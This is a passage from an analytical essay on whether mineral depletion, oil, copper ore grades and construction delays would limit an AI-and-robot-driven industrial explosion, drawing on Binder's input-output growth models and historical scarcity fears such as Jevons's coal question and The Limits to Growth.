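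This evidence doesn't test the barrier, because miners still work rock with far more than 0.1% copper, where copper has its own minerals. They have shown that plenty of copper remains above the barrier, where it is cheaper to extract. The amount in rock between today's grade of 0.58% and the barrier is uncertain, and it matters more to the plateau than the cost of copper from ordinary rock.

Skinner saw one possible intermediate source of copper in the metal-rich nodules that cover parts of the deep seabed. Some contain up to 1.5% copper, trapped inside manganese oxides. By his figures, producing that copper would take about 420 MJ per kilogram, some three and a half times as much energy as producing it from a typical ore in his day. But the best-studied field, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, contains only around 230 million tonnes of copper, or ten years of mining at the present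 rate. Skinner knew of no such intermediate source for most other scarce metals.

### A shortfall without exhaustion

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that copper supply could fall 10 million tonnes short of demand in 2040. It forecasts that demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, as people buy more air conditioners and electric cars and companies build more power lines and data centres. Without large new investments, mine output would peak at 27 million tonnes in 2030 and fall to 22 million by 2040. Recycling old products could provide another 10 million, up from 4 million now.

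Philibert and Arndt expect copper demand to double by 2050, a growth rate close to S&P Global's, but conclude that fears of scarcity are overstated. They think known deposits could meet that demand with the average ore grade falling only slightly, from 0.58% to about 0.53%.

Philibert and Arndt mainly ask whether enough copper is in the ground, while S&P Global asks whether companies will mine it in time. S&P Global estimates that reserves and resources equal about 130 years of present production. It projects a shortfall because old mines are running down and new ones take an average of 17 years to go from discovery to production, much of it taken up by permits, environmental reviews and talks with local people. Philibert and Arndt also see delay as the real risk, and note that discoveries have become rarer even though companies now spend far more on exploration.

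Mining companies and Google helped to fund the S&P Global study, and the miners would benefit from faster permits and more investment. S&P Global says the analysis is its own. A higher price would bring in more mines and scrap and persuade some buyers to use less, so the gap of 10 million tonnes is not a prediction of unmet demand. The study's figures on ageing mines and falling ore grades are harder to dismiss. The average grade at South American mines fell from 1.3% to 0.7% between 2000 and 2024.

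At one doubling a year, reserves would run out in less than five years, while a newly discovered deposit would take 17 years to become a mine at today's pace. Robots could drill and build much faster, and AI might prepare the paperwork in days, but neither can make a community agree to a mine. Even if a mine took only two years to open, demand would quadruple in that time, so companies would have to plan each generation of mines well ahead of demand. Slow openings could hold copper output down for years, but they would not lower the plateau, because the ore would still be there to mine later.

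### What a solar build-out would need

Binder calculated how much of each element his one-year solar power system would contain at several sizes, from 18 TW to 6,000 TW (6 PW), which would cover all land. The amounts below are in millions of tonnes. The last column is the reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Power at which reserves run out |
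|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | – | about 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | – | 490 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | over 2,000 | 1,600 TW |
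| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | over 260,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | beyond 6 PW |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | over 7,500,000 | beyond 6 PW |

The caesium and iodine needed would exceed reserves just below 100 TW, about two doublings from today. Tin would exceed its reserves at roughly 500 TW. Binder does not mention nickel as a problem, but by his figures the amount needed would exceed reserves soon after tin does, and identified resources at about 1,400 TW. Most of the nickel is in the batteries, where a nickel mesh helps to release oxygen during charging.

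Binder says that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, which is true only if the expected undiscovered resources exist. The system would use up today's reserves at 1.1 PW and identified resources at 1.7 PW. Adding the 3.5 billion tonnes that geologists expect to find would raise the limit to 5.7 PW, which is nearly full coverage.

Still, his design would contain about 1.8 billion tonnes of copper at 2,000 TW, compared with the 20 billion that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed in a footnote. Much of the saving comes from using aluminium to carry power over long distances.

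The table covers only the power system, but an economy also needs copper for motors, robots, machine tools, buildings and computers, which would compete for the same ore. The table doesn't count recycling losses either. The equipment lasts a year, so nearly all the metal would have to be recycled annually. If recycling lost 5% each time, a 1 PW system would need 44 million tonnes of new copper a year to stay the same size, almost twice what the world now mines.

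### Iodine, caesium and tin

The iodine shortage would be the easiest of these to solve, at least in principle. USGS's *Iodine* (2026) puts reserves at more than 6.3 million tonnes, most of them in Japan, and production outside the United States at about 34,000 tonnes a year. A 100 TW system would contain almost 270 years of that production. But the oceans contain about 90 billion tonnes of iodine, and a 1 PW system would need only a thousandth of that.

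But iodine is dilute, with a tonne spread through about 17 million tonnes of seawater. Pumping is not a serious obstacle, since lifting enough water for the 1 PW system by ten metres would take less than two days of the system's output. The filters or chemicals that catch the iodine would probably take more energy than pumping. Kelp also concentrates iodine from seawater, and nineteenth-century factories extracted it from kelp ash.

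Caesium makes up about 3 parts per million of the crust, slightly more than tin. It is hard to get because it behaves much like potassium and spreads through ordinary mica and feldspar, as Skinner described for lead. Only the rare mineral pollucite contains much of it. Seawater contains about 1/200 as much caesium as iodine.

Perovskite solar cells can be made without caesium. The first ones used small organic molecules instead, and researchers added caesium later, mainly to make the crystals more stable. Leaving it out might shorten the film's life, which is already the design's weak point. Silicon panels are a safer fallback. They need neither caesium nor iodine, but they take far more energy to make. If the world had to use silicon for everything beyond 60 TW, growth would be slower, but panels could cover just as much land.

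Tin is scarce even before anyone builds such a system. Friedline (2026), in *Tin*, gives annual production of 290,000 tonnes and reserves of just over 6 million tonnes, enough for 3.9 annual doublings of production. He says world resources are extensive but gives no total. Aluminium, glass, plastic or tin-free steel can replace tin in cans, and epoxy resins can replace some solder. In Binder's film, titanium dioxide could probably replace the layers of tin oxide that carry electrons. The lower perovskite layer in such cells also usually contains tin, which is much harder to replace there.

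### Aluminium instead of copper

Aluminium is the main substitute for copper because it is the next-best cheap conductor and about a thousand times more common in the crust. An aluminium wire conducts only 61% as well as a copper wire of the same size, so it needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current with the same loss. The larger wire still weighs half as much as the copper one because aluminium is much less dense.

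By Binder's figures, making a kilogram of aluminium takes 76 MJ and making a kilogram of copper takes 37 MJ. An equivalent aluminium wire weighs half as much as a copper one, so the two take almost the same energy to make. Replacing copper with aluminium in a long power line therefore takes little or no extra energy.

Aluminium's extra bulk matters where space is tight, as in a robot's wrist. An electric motor with aluminium windings has to be larger or less efficient than one with copper. S&P Global points to densely packed AI servers, where thicker cables would block airflow and copper also carries heat away better. It concludes that companies have already made most of the feasible substitutions.

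That conclusion reflects today's prices. S&P Global reports that the industry long expected buyers to start switching to aluminium when copper cost about 3.5 to 4 times as much. In 2024 the ratio on the London Metal Exchange was about 3.8. Choices made at that ratio are a poor guide to what engineers would do if copper cost thirty times as much. They could use larger motors, put power lines above ground and redesign machines to leave more room for cables.

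Copper also has uses that don't require an electrical conductor. Flanagan lists plastic as a substitute for copper in water pipes and drains, optical fibre in telecommunications, and titanium and steel in heat exchangers. Construction uses 42% of the copper products consumed in the United States, more than any other sector.

If engineers could cut the copper in each unit of output by 90%, known and suspected deposits would allow 10.6 doublings instead of 7.2. An economy a hundred times larger would then contain about 5 billion tonnes of copper, roughly what those deposits and today's copper products could together supply. A tenfold cut is ambitious, but engineers would have a strong reason to attempt it once the economy had doubled six times.

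### The age of substitutability

In *The Age of Substitutability* (1976), the physicist Alvin Weinberg and the engineer H. E. Goeller argued that substitution could eventually let society live almost entirely on materials too abundant to run out, with little loss in living standards. Society would mainly use steel, aluminium, magnesium, titanium, glass, cement, wood and plastic. Their argument depended on a plentiful source of clean energy, which solar panels could now provide.

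Goeller and Weinberg allowed three exceptions: phosphorus, a few trace elements that crops need, and the carbon and hydrogen in fossil fuels. None of them looks like a tight limit on an industrial explosion. Phosphorus goes mainly into fertiliser, and demand for food would not rise in proportion to industrial output. Known phosphate reserves would last about 300 years at the present rate. Crops need only tiny amounts of copper, zinc and similar trace elements. Carbon and hydrogen can come from air and water if there is enough electricity.

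Skinner was less confident that machines could do without scarce metals. He called metals "the enzymes of industry", and expected more complex machines to need a greater variety of them. This is a good objection to the idea that industry could rely on steel and glass alone, because a gram of a rare element in a catalyst or a laser can matter more than a tonne of girders.

For rarer metals, the main question is how much of today's demand would remain if the price rose a hundredfold. A use that takes only grams is affordable even at a very high price per kilogram. Copper is a bigger problem because industry uses it by the tonne in almost everything.

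### Gold and silver from ordinary rock

Gold and silver look like the clearest counterexamples to the idea that industry could get its materials from ordinary rock. Gold makes up about 3 parts per billion of the crust. Mines produce roughly 3,300 tonnes a year, and getting that much from ordinary rock would require processing 1.1 trillion tonnes, ten times the weight of everything people now extract from the Earth.

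Based on Skinner's figures for copper ore, digging and grinding this rock would take more than half the energy the world uses. Breaking it down chemically, based on his figure for clay, would take about 560 TW, or 28 times today's energy use. At $10 per gigajoule, that energy alone would cost $176 trillion a year, more than the world's annual output of about $120 trillion. Silver is about twenty times more common, but producing today's 25,000 tonnes the same way would still cost nearly half of world output.

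So the objection that gold would cost more than the whole economy is correct on these assumptions. The estimate for breaking down the rock may be too high for gold, since Skinner lists it among the few elements that often form separate minerals at very low concentrations. Even so, producing today's amount from ordinary rock would be ruinously expensive.

Most gold goes into jewellery, bars and coins, while industry, including electronics, uses only about 320 tonnes a year. People already own around 215,000 tonnes, enough to supply industry for almost 700 years at the present rate, or for nearly nine years if use doubled every year. Chipmakers have also replaced much of the gold wire in their products with copper.

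Silver is a more serious case because industry uses more than half of it, much of that in solar panels and electronics. Reserves would last about 25 years at the present rate of use, or just over four years if use doubled every year. Philibert and Arndt report that 71% of silver comes from mines that mainly produce zinc, lead, copper or gold, so mining more copper would also produce more silver. Silver conducts only about 6% better than copper, though. Some makers of solar panels are already switching to copper contacts, and Binder's film contains no silver.

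Some uses of scarce elements might still have no substitute. If a hundredfold larger economy used 1% of its 2,000 TW to break down ordinary rock, it could extract about 120 tonnes of gold a year, over a third of what industry uses now. That is little gold for 20 TW, as much power as the whole world uses today, but it would be enough for many catalysts and electrical contacts.

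## Oil and worsening ores in a model of an automated economy

A metal gets harder to mine long before it runs out. Miners take the richest and shallowest deposits first, so each later tonne takes more digging, crushing and equipment. This slows growth because more machines have to go to mines instead of factories. The size of the slowdown depends on how large a part mining plays in making more machines. Economists can estimate that part from tables that governments already compile.

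### Input-output tables and the fastest possible growth

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. One column lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and another lists the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could switch to making arms.

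Other tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. Together, the tables are enough to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

The simplest case is an economy with one industry that makes one product, which serves as both its raw material and its equipment. To make one unit a year, the industry uses up *a* units as inputs and needs *b* units of equipment, of which a fraction δ wears out each year. That leaves 1 − *a* units to invest, so

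*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − δ.

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, *g* is 0.90 a year. Because growth compounds continuously, output doubles in 0.693/0.90 years, or about nine months.

Now suppose that mines hold 3% of the equipment and that poorer ore triples the equipment they need. The economy then needs 6% more equipment for the same output, so *b* rises from 0.50 to 0.53, growth falls to about 0.84 a year, and each doubling takes almost three weeks longer.

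With more than one industry, the proportions between them also matter. Suppose that making a machine takes half a tonne of steel, that a factory making one machine a year contains half a machine's worth of equipment, and that producing a tonne of steel a year takes one machine. Making one machine a year therefore takes half a machine in the factory and half in the steelworks. The machines can replicate themselves once a year, and after 10% wear they again grow at 0.90 a year. The economy can sustain this rate only if it makes exactly two machines for every tonne of steel. If it starts with too many steelworks and too few machine factories, it has to correct the balance before it can grow at that rate.

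For hundreds of industries, a computer solves the same problem in the form

*x* = (*A* + *D*)*x* + *gBx*,

where *x* lists the output of each industry, and the tables *A*, *D* and *B* give the inputs, the replacements for worn-out equipment and the equipment itself, per unit of output. Only one value of *g* gives every industry a positive output, and that is the von Neumann growth rate.

### American industry without workers

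In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applied this method to 398 American industries, using tables for 2017. He added the roads, water systems and public power plants that companies rely on, and replaced all the workers with robots and AI servers. In his central case, a robot with a $30,000 body runs around the clock and does the physical work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the cognitive work of about 130 full-time employees. He modelled robots and computing as two more industries, which need steel, electronics and power like the rest.

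| How long plants run | Growth per year with free labour | With robots and computers | If robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Binder's central growth rate, from the third row, is 0.788 a year, or a doubling every ten and a half months. In his table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips raises the doubling time to 18 months, which contradicts the statement in his later article that even such an increase would not affect growth significantly. The cost could be more than ten times higher, because his estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

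The result seems to hold outside the United States too. Using coarser data and assuming labour is free, Binder found rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average across 16 countries was 0.54, the same as the American figure on that data. He excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because their statistics were faulty, and found no reliable data for China.

### Mining poorer ore

Binder assumes that when the share of metal in the ore halves, mines need twice as much equipment per tonne of metal, while smelters need no more than before. He then estimates how much more equipment mines would need per tonne of metal in a larger economy.

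| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Dysprosium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |

Dysprosium, which helps the magnets in motors withstand heat, occurs mixed with other rare-earth elements. An economy that needed more of it would have to process 50 to 100 times the dysprosium's weight in unwanted material.

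To see how this would affect growth, Binder multiplied the equipment needs of each group of mines and recalculated the whole economy's growth rate, which was 0.788 before the change.

| Mines that need more equipment | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Other minerals, such as stone and sand | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.725 | 0.662 |
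| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| All of them | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

Over the first several doublings, Binder expects equipment needs to multiply by two to three for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and by about 1.5 for iron and other ores. Together, these increases reduce growth by about 0.02 a year, which lengthens each doubling by about eight days. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc account for only 0.002 to 0.004 of that 0.02. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even tripling its equipment takes few machines away from other industries.

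Binder thinks 0.02 is too high, because manufacturers would switch to cheaper materials. But his test changes only the mines' equipment, and poorer ore also takes more fuel, power and explosives. If mines in the one-industry example use up 0.5% of output and this also triples, growth falls to 0.82 instead of 0.84. The loss is still small, so the omission does not undermine his result.

His estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size (3.3 doublings). By then copper miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper, close to Skinner's mineralogical barrier. If industry then had to mine ordinary rock and still used as much copper per unit of output, his figures imply that the energy needed per unit would more than quadruple, and growth would slow far more than the table suggests. The small loss from poorer ores therefore applies only to the first three or four doublings. After that,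 the loss would stay small only if engineers had replaced most of the copper with aluminium.

### Oil runs out early

Oil differs from copper because people burn most of it. It also has a larger effect on growth, because oil and gas companies own far more equipment than any other part of mining. Binder estimates that the world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil and could still recover about 1,500 billion, at rising cost. Onshore wells in the Middle East break even at $27 a barrel, and Arctic wells at $90.

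Binder says that building an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the oil. He estimates that about a third of all the oil extracted so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and machines that now exist. Building three more sets would take the remaining 1,500 billion barrels and leave nothing for lorries, aircraft or plastics in the meantime. In an appendix, he includes these uses and estimates that one more set would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. At that rate, the oil would run out when the economy was about three times its present size.

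The 500 billion figure is probably too high, since much of what that oil built has worn out. A rough alternative starts from present use, about 36 billion barrels a year. Binder's figures imply that about 40% of this, or 15 billion barrels, goes into investment. If the world's buildings and machines equal about twelve years of investment, replacing them all would take 180 billion barrels. The remaining oil could then support an economy about nine times today's size, or just over three doublings, before counting any other uses. The stock formula, which assumes that oil use rises in proportion to total output, gives 4.9 doublings if output doubles every year.

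In all these estimates, oil runs out within five doublings. Shale containing kerogen, a solid that yields oil when heated, might supply another 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels. But even doubling the remaining stock would allow at most one more doubling before oil runs out.

Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only about 16% of the recoverable supply. Binder expects gas to become a limit when the economy is eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support a much larger economy still, because people have mined 400 billion tonnes so far and more than 9,600 billion remain. Chemical plants can turn either gas or coal into liquid fuel, so ships and aircraft could keep running after the oil ran out.

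Climate damage limits coal use more tightly than the amount of coal in the ground does. Burning fossil fuels releases about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If emissions doubled every year, the first five doublings would release about 1,700 billion tonnes and the first seven about 6,900 billion. Climate scientists estimate that every thousand billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Five doublings would add about 0.8°C to the warming so far, and seven would add about 3°C. Because the climate takes years to respond, much of this warming would come after the growth that caused it.

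### Growth without fossil fuels

Binder also modelled an economy that runs entirely on electricity. He replaced every three units of energy from fuel with one unit of electricity and rebuilt the model's power industry using projected costs for 2030.

| Energy supply | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | 0.79 | 11 |
| Today's mix, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 |
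| Solar without batteries | 0.68 | 12 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 |

Growth is slower because solar and nuclear plants need most of their investment before they produce any power. Someone who builds a solar farm in effect buys 25 years of energy in advance, whereas a gas plant costs less to build and its owner buys fuel as it runs. If the economy doubles every year, the panels deliver nearly all their energy when the economy is many times larger. The machines that made the panels could have produced far more in the meantime by making other machines.

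The solar figures are probably too high. Four hours of batteries cannot power a factory through the night, and replacing three units of fuel with one of electricity is optimistic for heavy industry. But light panels that last only a year could remove most of the slowdown, if they worked. Either way, giving up fossil fuels affects how fast output grows but not the limit set by sunlight.

### Methods from 2017

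A note accompanying an online copy of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, says that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." This criticism is fair, because the tables cannot show whether machines will ever be able to do all the work. They also describe the factories of 2017, which companies designed around human workers and human wages.

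Factories designed for robots could probably grow faster. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder leaves out offices, drivers' cabs, payroll departments and other things that industry needs only because it employs people. He also assumes better management and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. His central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

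Part of the gain comes from going back to old methods. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017, because manufacturers have since replaced workers with machines. An old steel mill needed more workers but less equipment per tonne, which is an advantage if robots are cheap. Binder took 97 products comparable across the decades and had a computer choose the best method from five different years. He calls this part a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainties. He did not repeat the depletion test for it, and older methods might well use more ore and coal.

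Assuming fixed methods can also make a shortage look worse than it would be. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a study of the Industrial Revolution in which population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750 onwards. Under the old methods, land would have become much scarcer and rents would have soared, so an economist using an input-output table from 1750 would have expected a shortage of land to stop growth. Instead, rents stayed almost flat, most likely because coal replaced much of what forests and fields had supplied.

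Work that machines cannot do is a harder problem. Jones and Tonetti calculated that past productivity growth would have fallen dramatically if the set of automated tasks had stopped expanding, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

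This reply assumes that anyone can learn the remaining task, and even then output could rise only 20-fold. That is 4.3 doublings, about half as many as sunlight on land allows. If people still did one task in 100, the limit would be 6.6 doublings. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. If they had not, labour would determine where output levels off, so this objection concerns how high output could rise as well as how fast.

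### Construction delays and computer chips

Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. If equipment could multiply at a rate *r* with no delay, but each new piece takes τ years to start working, the growth rate satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*g*τ).

With *r* at 0.8 a year and a delay of one year, growth falls to 0.49 a year. Making the equipment ten times as productive raises this only to about 1.6, so slow building limits the gain from better machines.

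At the speeds in Binder's first model, though, delays slow growth less than one might expect. If buildings take effect after six months and equipment after about five weeks, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.66. A two-year wait for buildings lowers it to 0.48, which is still a doubling in less than 18 months. The average wait is only about half the construction time, because materials keep arriving until just before a factory opens. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so its materials waited less than three months on average.

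The first doubling would take longer than later ones because today's economy makes too little machinery and metal for the fastest growth. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% now, and metals 6.7%, compared with 0.6%. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly American industry could change its mix without cutting today's consumption. Power and other utilities are the slowest key industries to expand, taking 2.4 to 4.3 years to double their output, depending on how many hours plants run. With half of output going into investment and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even if plants run around the clock, and the second takes another 2.3 years.

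Chip factories could hold growth back further, since they are among the most complicated plants to build. In an online discussion, Binder, writing as djbinder, argued that chips are too small a part of all equipment to matter much and that companies could make up for long lead times by expanding production. But he admitted that he had not studied the question in detail, and that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chipmaking into a larger industry. This is a real weakness, because the tables measure machinery in dollars, and a billion dollars of ordinary machine tools cannot print a modern chip. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. A chip shortage could delay growth by years but, like slow silicon refining, would not lower the plateau.

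### Soaring prices and missing customers

If investors all wanted machinery, metal and electricity at once, prices would soar. Binder agrees that physical goods would become more expensive at first. High prices would push owners to run idle factories and draw equipment away from less profitable uses, which is how a market would produce the change of mix that he models. His model holds consumption at today's level by assumption, but in a real boom companies building robots might outbid families for cars and heating. Interest rates would rise too, since few lenders would accept 5% on a mortgage if a new factory returned 50%. Governments might well slow the boom for these reasons, which would delay the plateau without lowering it.

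Consumer demand would slow growth without stopping it, which answers another objection, that nobody would buy so much. With twice the mining equipment and realistic delays, Binder's growth rate is 0.59 a year if all output goes into making more machines. A standard economic model of how people balance present and future consumption lowers that to 0.32, or a doubling every 2.2 years, with people consuming more each year.

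The economic objection that bears most directly on the height of the plateau is that people may eventually have enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings. His case for growth beyond that rests largely on competition between countries. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the output of the second after two years. Countries that feared each other might therefore keep building long after their citizens had stopped wanting more goods. Without such a race, growth could end after four or five doublings, with plenty of ore and sunlight left.

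### A model without a ceiling

In Binder's model, doubling every industry doubles output, whatever the size of the economy, so growth continues at the same rate forever unless someone changes the figures. Binder has to add the effect of poorer ore manually, by raising the amount of equipment that mines need. The model alone therefore doesn't show where output would level off.

In the one-industry example, the formula implies that growth would stop once mines needed about 300 times as much equipment as now. Extending the last row of Binder's depletion table in the same way gives about 60 times, mostly because of oil and gas. An economy that had given up oil could tolerate a larger increase in the equipment needed to mine metals, provided it also had the energy to process the rock. Converting these multiples into a number of doublings would require knowing how much metal remains at each grade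 of ore, which is still uncertain for copper.

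## Past fears that a mineral would run out

Geologists do not know how much copper lies in rock between today's ore and Skinner's mineralogical barrier, so the case for a high plateau rests partly on history. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is hard to find a rare and valuable mineral whose available reserves have been used up. They link to *Hang on, are there ANY lost minerals?*, by a journalist who planned a series of posts about exhausted materials but gave up after the first, on malachite (Conway, 2024). Good pieces of this green copper mineral have become harder to find, but plenty remains.

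Readers sent him suggestions, but none proved correct. Wikipedia listed the finest white marble from Carrara in Italy as exhausted, but people in the trade told him that enough was left for 400 years or more. Whitby jet and Blue John, two ornamental stones, have become scarce in Britain, but similar stone exists elsewhere. His search was informal and missed at least one mineral that miners did exhaust.

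The claim is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because ore that becomes too expensive to mine stops counting as reserves. People could give up a mineral because of its cost without ever using up its reserves. For the plateau, a more useful question is whether scarcity has ever stopped an industry's growth.

### Jevons and British coal

Britain's coal industry did stop growing. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that British output was about 84 million tons in 1861 and was growing by 3.5% a year, doubling every 20 years. If that continued, Britain would be mining 2.6 billion tons a year by 1961. Within 110 years it would have used more than 100 billion tons, but geologists estimated that there were about 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface.

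Jevons did not expect miners to reach those figures. *Notes on Economic and Statistical Works* (1906) quotes his conclusion that the rate of growth could not last and that the check on growth would become noticeable within a century. He called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and said the country might one day have to pay dearly for fuel but would never lack it. Two royal commissions mistook his figures for a prediction, and when coal use fell short of those figures, the commissions' reports discredited his argument.

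Jevons's actual forecast, as Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* relates, was that deeper seams would make coal more expensive and end Britain's industrial supremacy, possibly within a lifetime. He even expected coal output to sink towards zero eventually, because a mine, unlike a farm, can't yield the same amount for ever.

British coal output peaked at about 290 million tonnes in 1913, less than four times the 1861 level, and the last deep mine closed in 2015. By then, miners had extracted roughly 25 billion tonnes since Jevons wrote, less than a third of the reserves geologists had estimated. Jevons was right that output would stop growing within a century, and partly right about the reason, since deep British seams eventually could not compete with foreign coal. But British industry kept growing on oil, gas and imported fuel. Jevons had considered petroleum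 but rejected it because he thought its supply was much smaller and less certain than coal's.

Jevons was right to doubt that efficiency would reduce coal use. Scottish ironworks had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two thirds, but they made so much more iron that they burned ten times as much coal in total.

### Crookes and the nitrate supply

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world would run short of wheat by about 1931. Little new farmland was left, so each field would have to yield more, which required nitrogen fertiliser. Farmers got much of it from sodium nitrate, which miners dug from the desert in northern Chile, and Crookes expected those deposits to last only a few decades. By the mid-1870s, workers had already used up an earlier source, the guano (dried seabird droppings) on the Chincha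 Islands off Peru.

Crookes wanted chemists to solve the problem. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but most crops cannot use it until its tightly bound molecules are split. In 1909 Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst to make ammonia, and the German company BASF opened the first factory in 1913. Factories now make more than 180 million tonnes of ammonia a year. Chile never ran out of nitrate. Conway includes caliche, the Chilean ore, in a later series on minerals that companies still mine, though most people think they stopped long ago.

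The nitrogen episode is the strongest historical support for a high plateau, because chemists replaced a limited stock with a supply that industry cannot exhaust. The air holds about 4,000 trillion tonnes of nitrogen, and turning it into ammonia now takes between 1 and 2% of the world's energy supply. Industry could get carbon from the air in much the same way, but there is no comparable source of copper.

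The change was also slow. Fifteen years passed between Crookes's speech and the first factory, and synthetic nitrogen did not overtake Chilean nitrate until the 1920s. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than 30,000-fold in fifteen years.

### *The Limits to Growth*

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a table of mineral reserves and a set of computer scenarios. People often quote the table as if it were the book's forecast. The table shows how many years known reserves of 19 materials would last at constant use, with use growing at the expected rate, and with the same growth but five times the reserves. The last column of the table below gives today's reserves for comparison.

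| Material | Years at constant use | Years if use grew | Years if use grew, with five times the reserves | Today's reserves, in years of today's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | about 20 |
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 42 | about 25 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 | about 40 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | 43 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 | 95 |

Read as a forecast, the table was badly wrong. It implied that gold would run out by about 1980 and copper in the early 1990s. After half a century of mining, today's reserves of most resources in the table would last longer at the current rate of use than the 1970 reserves would have lasted at the 1970 rate. EPRINC's *The Origins of Resource Pessimism and its Consequences* (2020) also compares the book's estimates with updated ones, as part of a history of fears that food, minerals or energy would run short.

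But Meadows and her colleagues included the table to show how growth shortens how long a stock lasts, and they added the fivefold column to allow for discoveries. They concluded that most of the important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years, a prediction nobody can check until 2072.

Copper lasted longer than the table implied partly because demand grew slowly. Miners have extracted roughly 700 million tonnes since 1970 and reserves are now 980 million, which together make more than five times the 308 million tonnes listed in the book. The column that assumed five times the known reserves was therefore close to right about the stock, but it also assumed growth of 4.6% a year, and mine output has grown by a little over 2%. At 4.6%, by the book's figures, all that copper would have run out by about 2020. Higher demand would also have led companies to explore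 more, so they might have found more, but an industrial explosion would need far faster growth than either rate.

The scenarios came from a model of population, food, industrial output, resources and pollution. Its "standard run" assumed enough resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use, far longer than most reserves in the table would last. Murphy notes that most runs ended in collapse before 2100, and that doubling the resources, recycling aggressively and controlling pollution still did not keep growth going. Only limiting industrial output from 1975 and holding birth rates equal to death rates prevented collapse.

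Graham Turner found that the world has followed the standard run so far, according to the Geological Society's *Limits to growth revisited*. This is weak evidence of a coming collapse, because the standard run shows growth for most of the years we can compare with real data so far.

In the model, output tends to overshoot because depletion and pollution take decades to change how people behave. Even if companies took only five years to change what they built in response to a growing shortage, an economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time.

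### The bet on five metals

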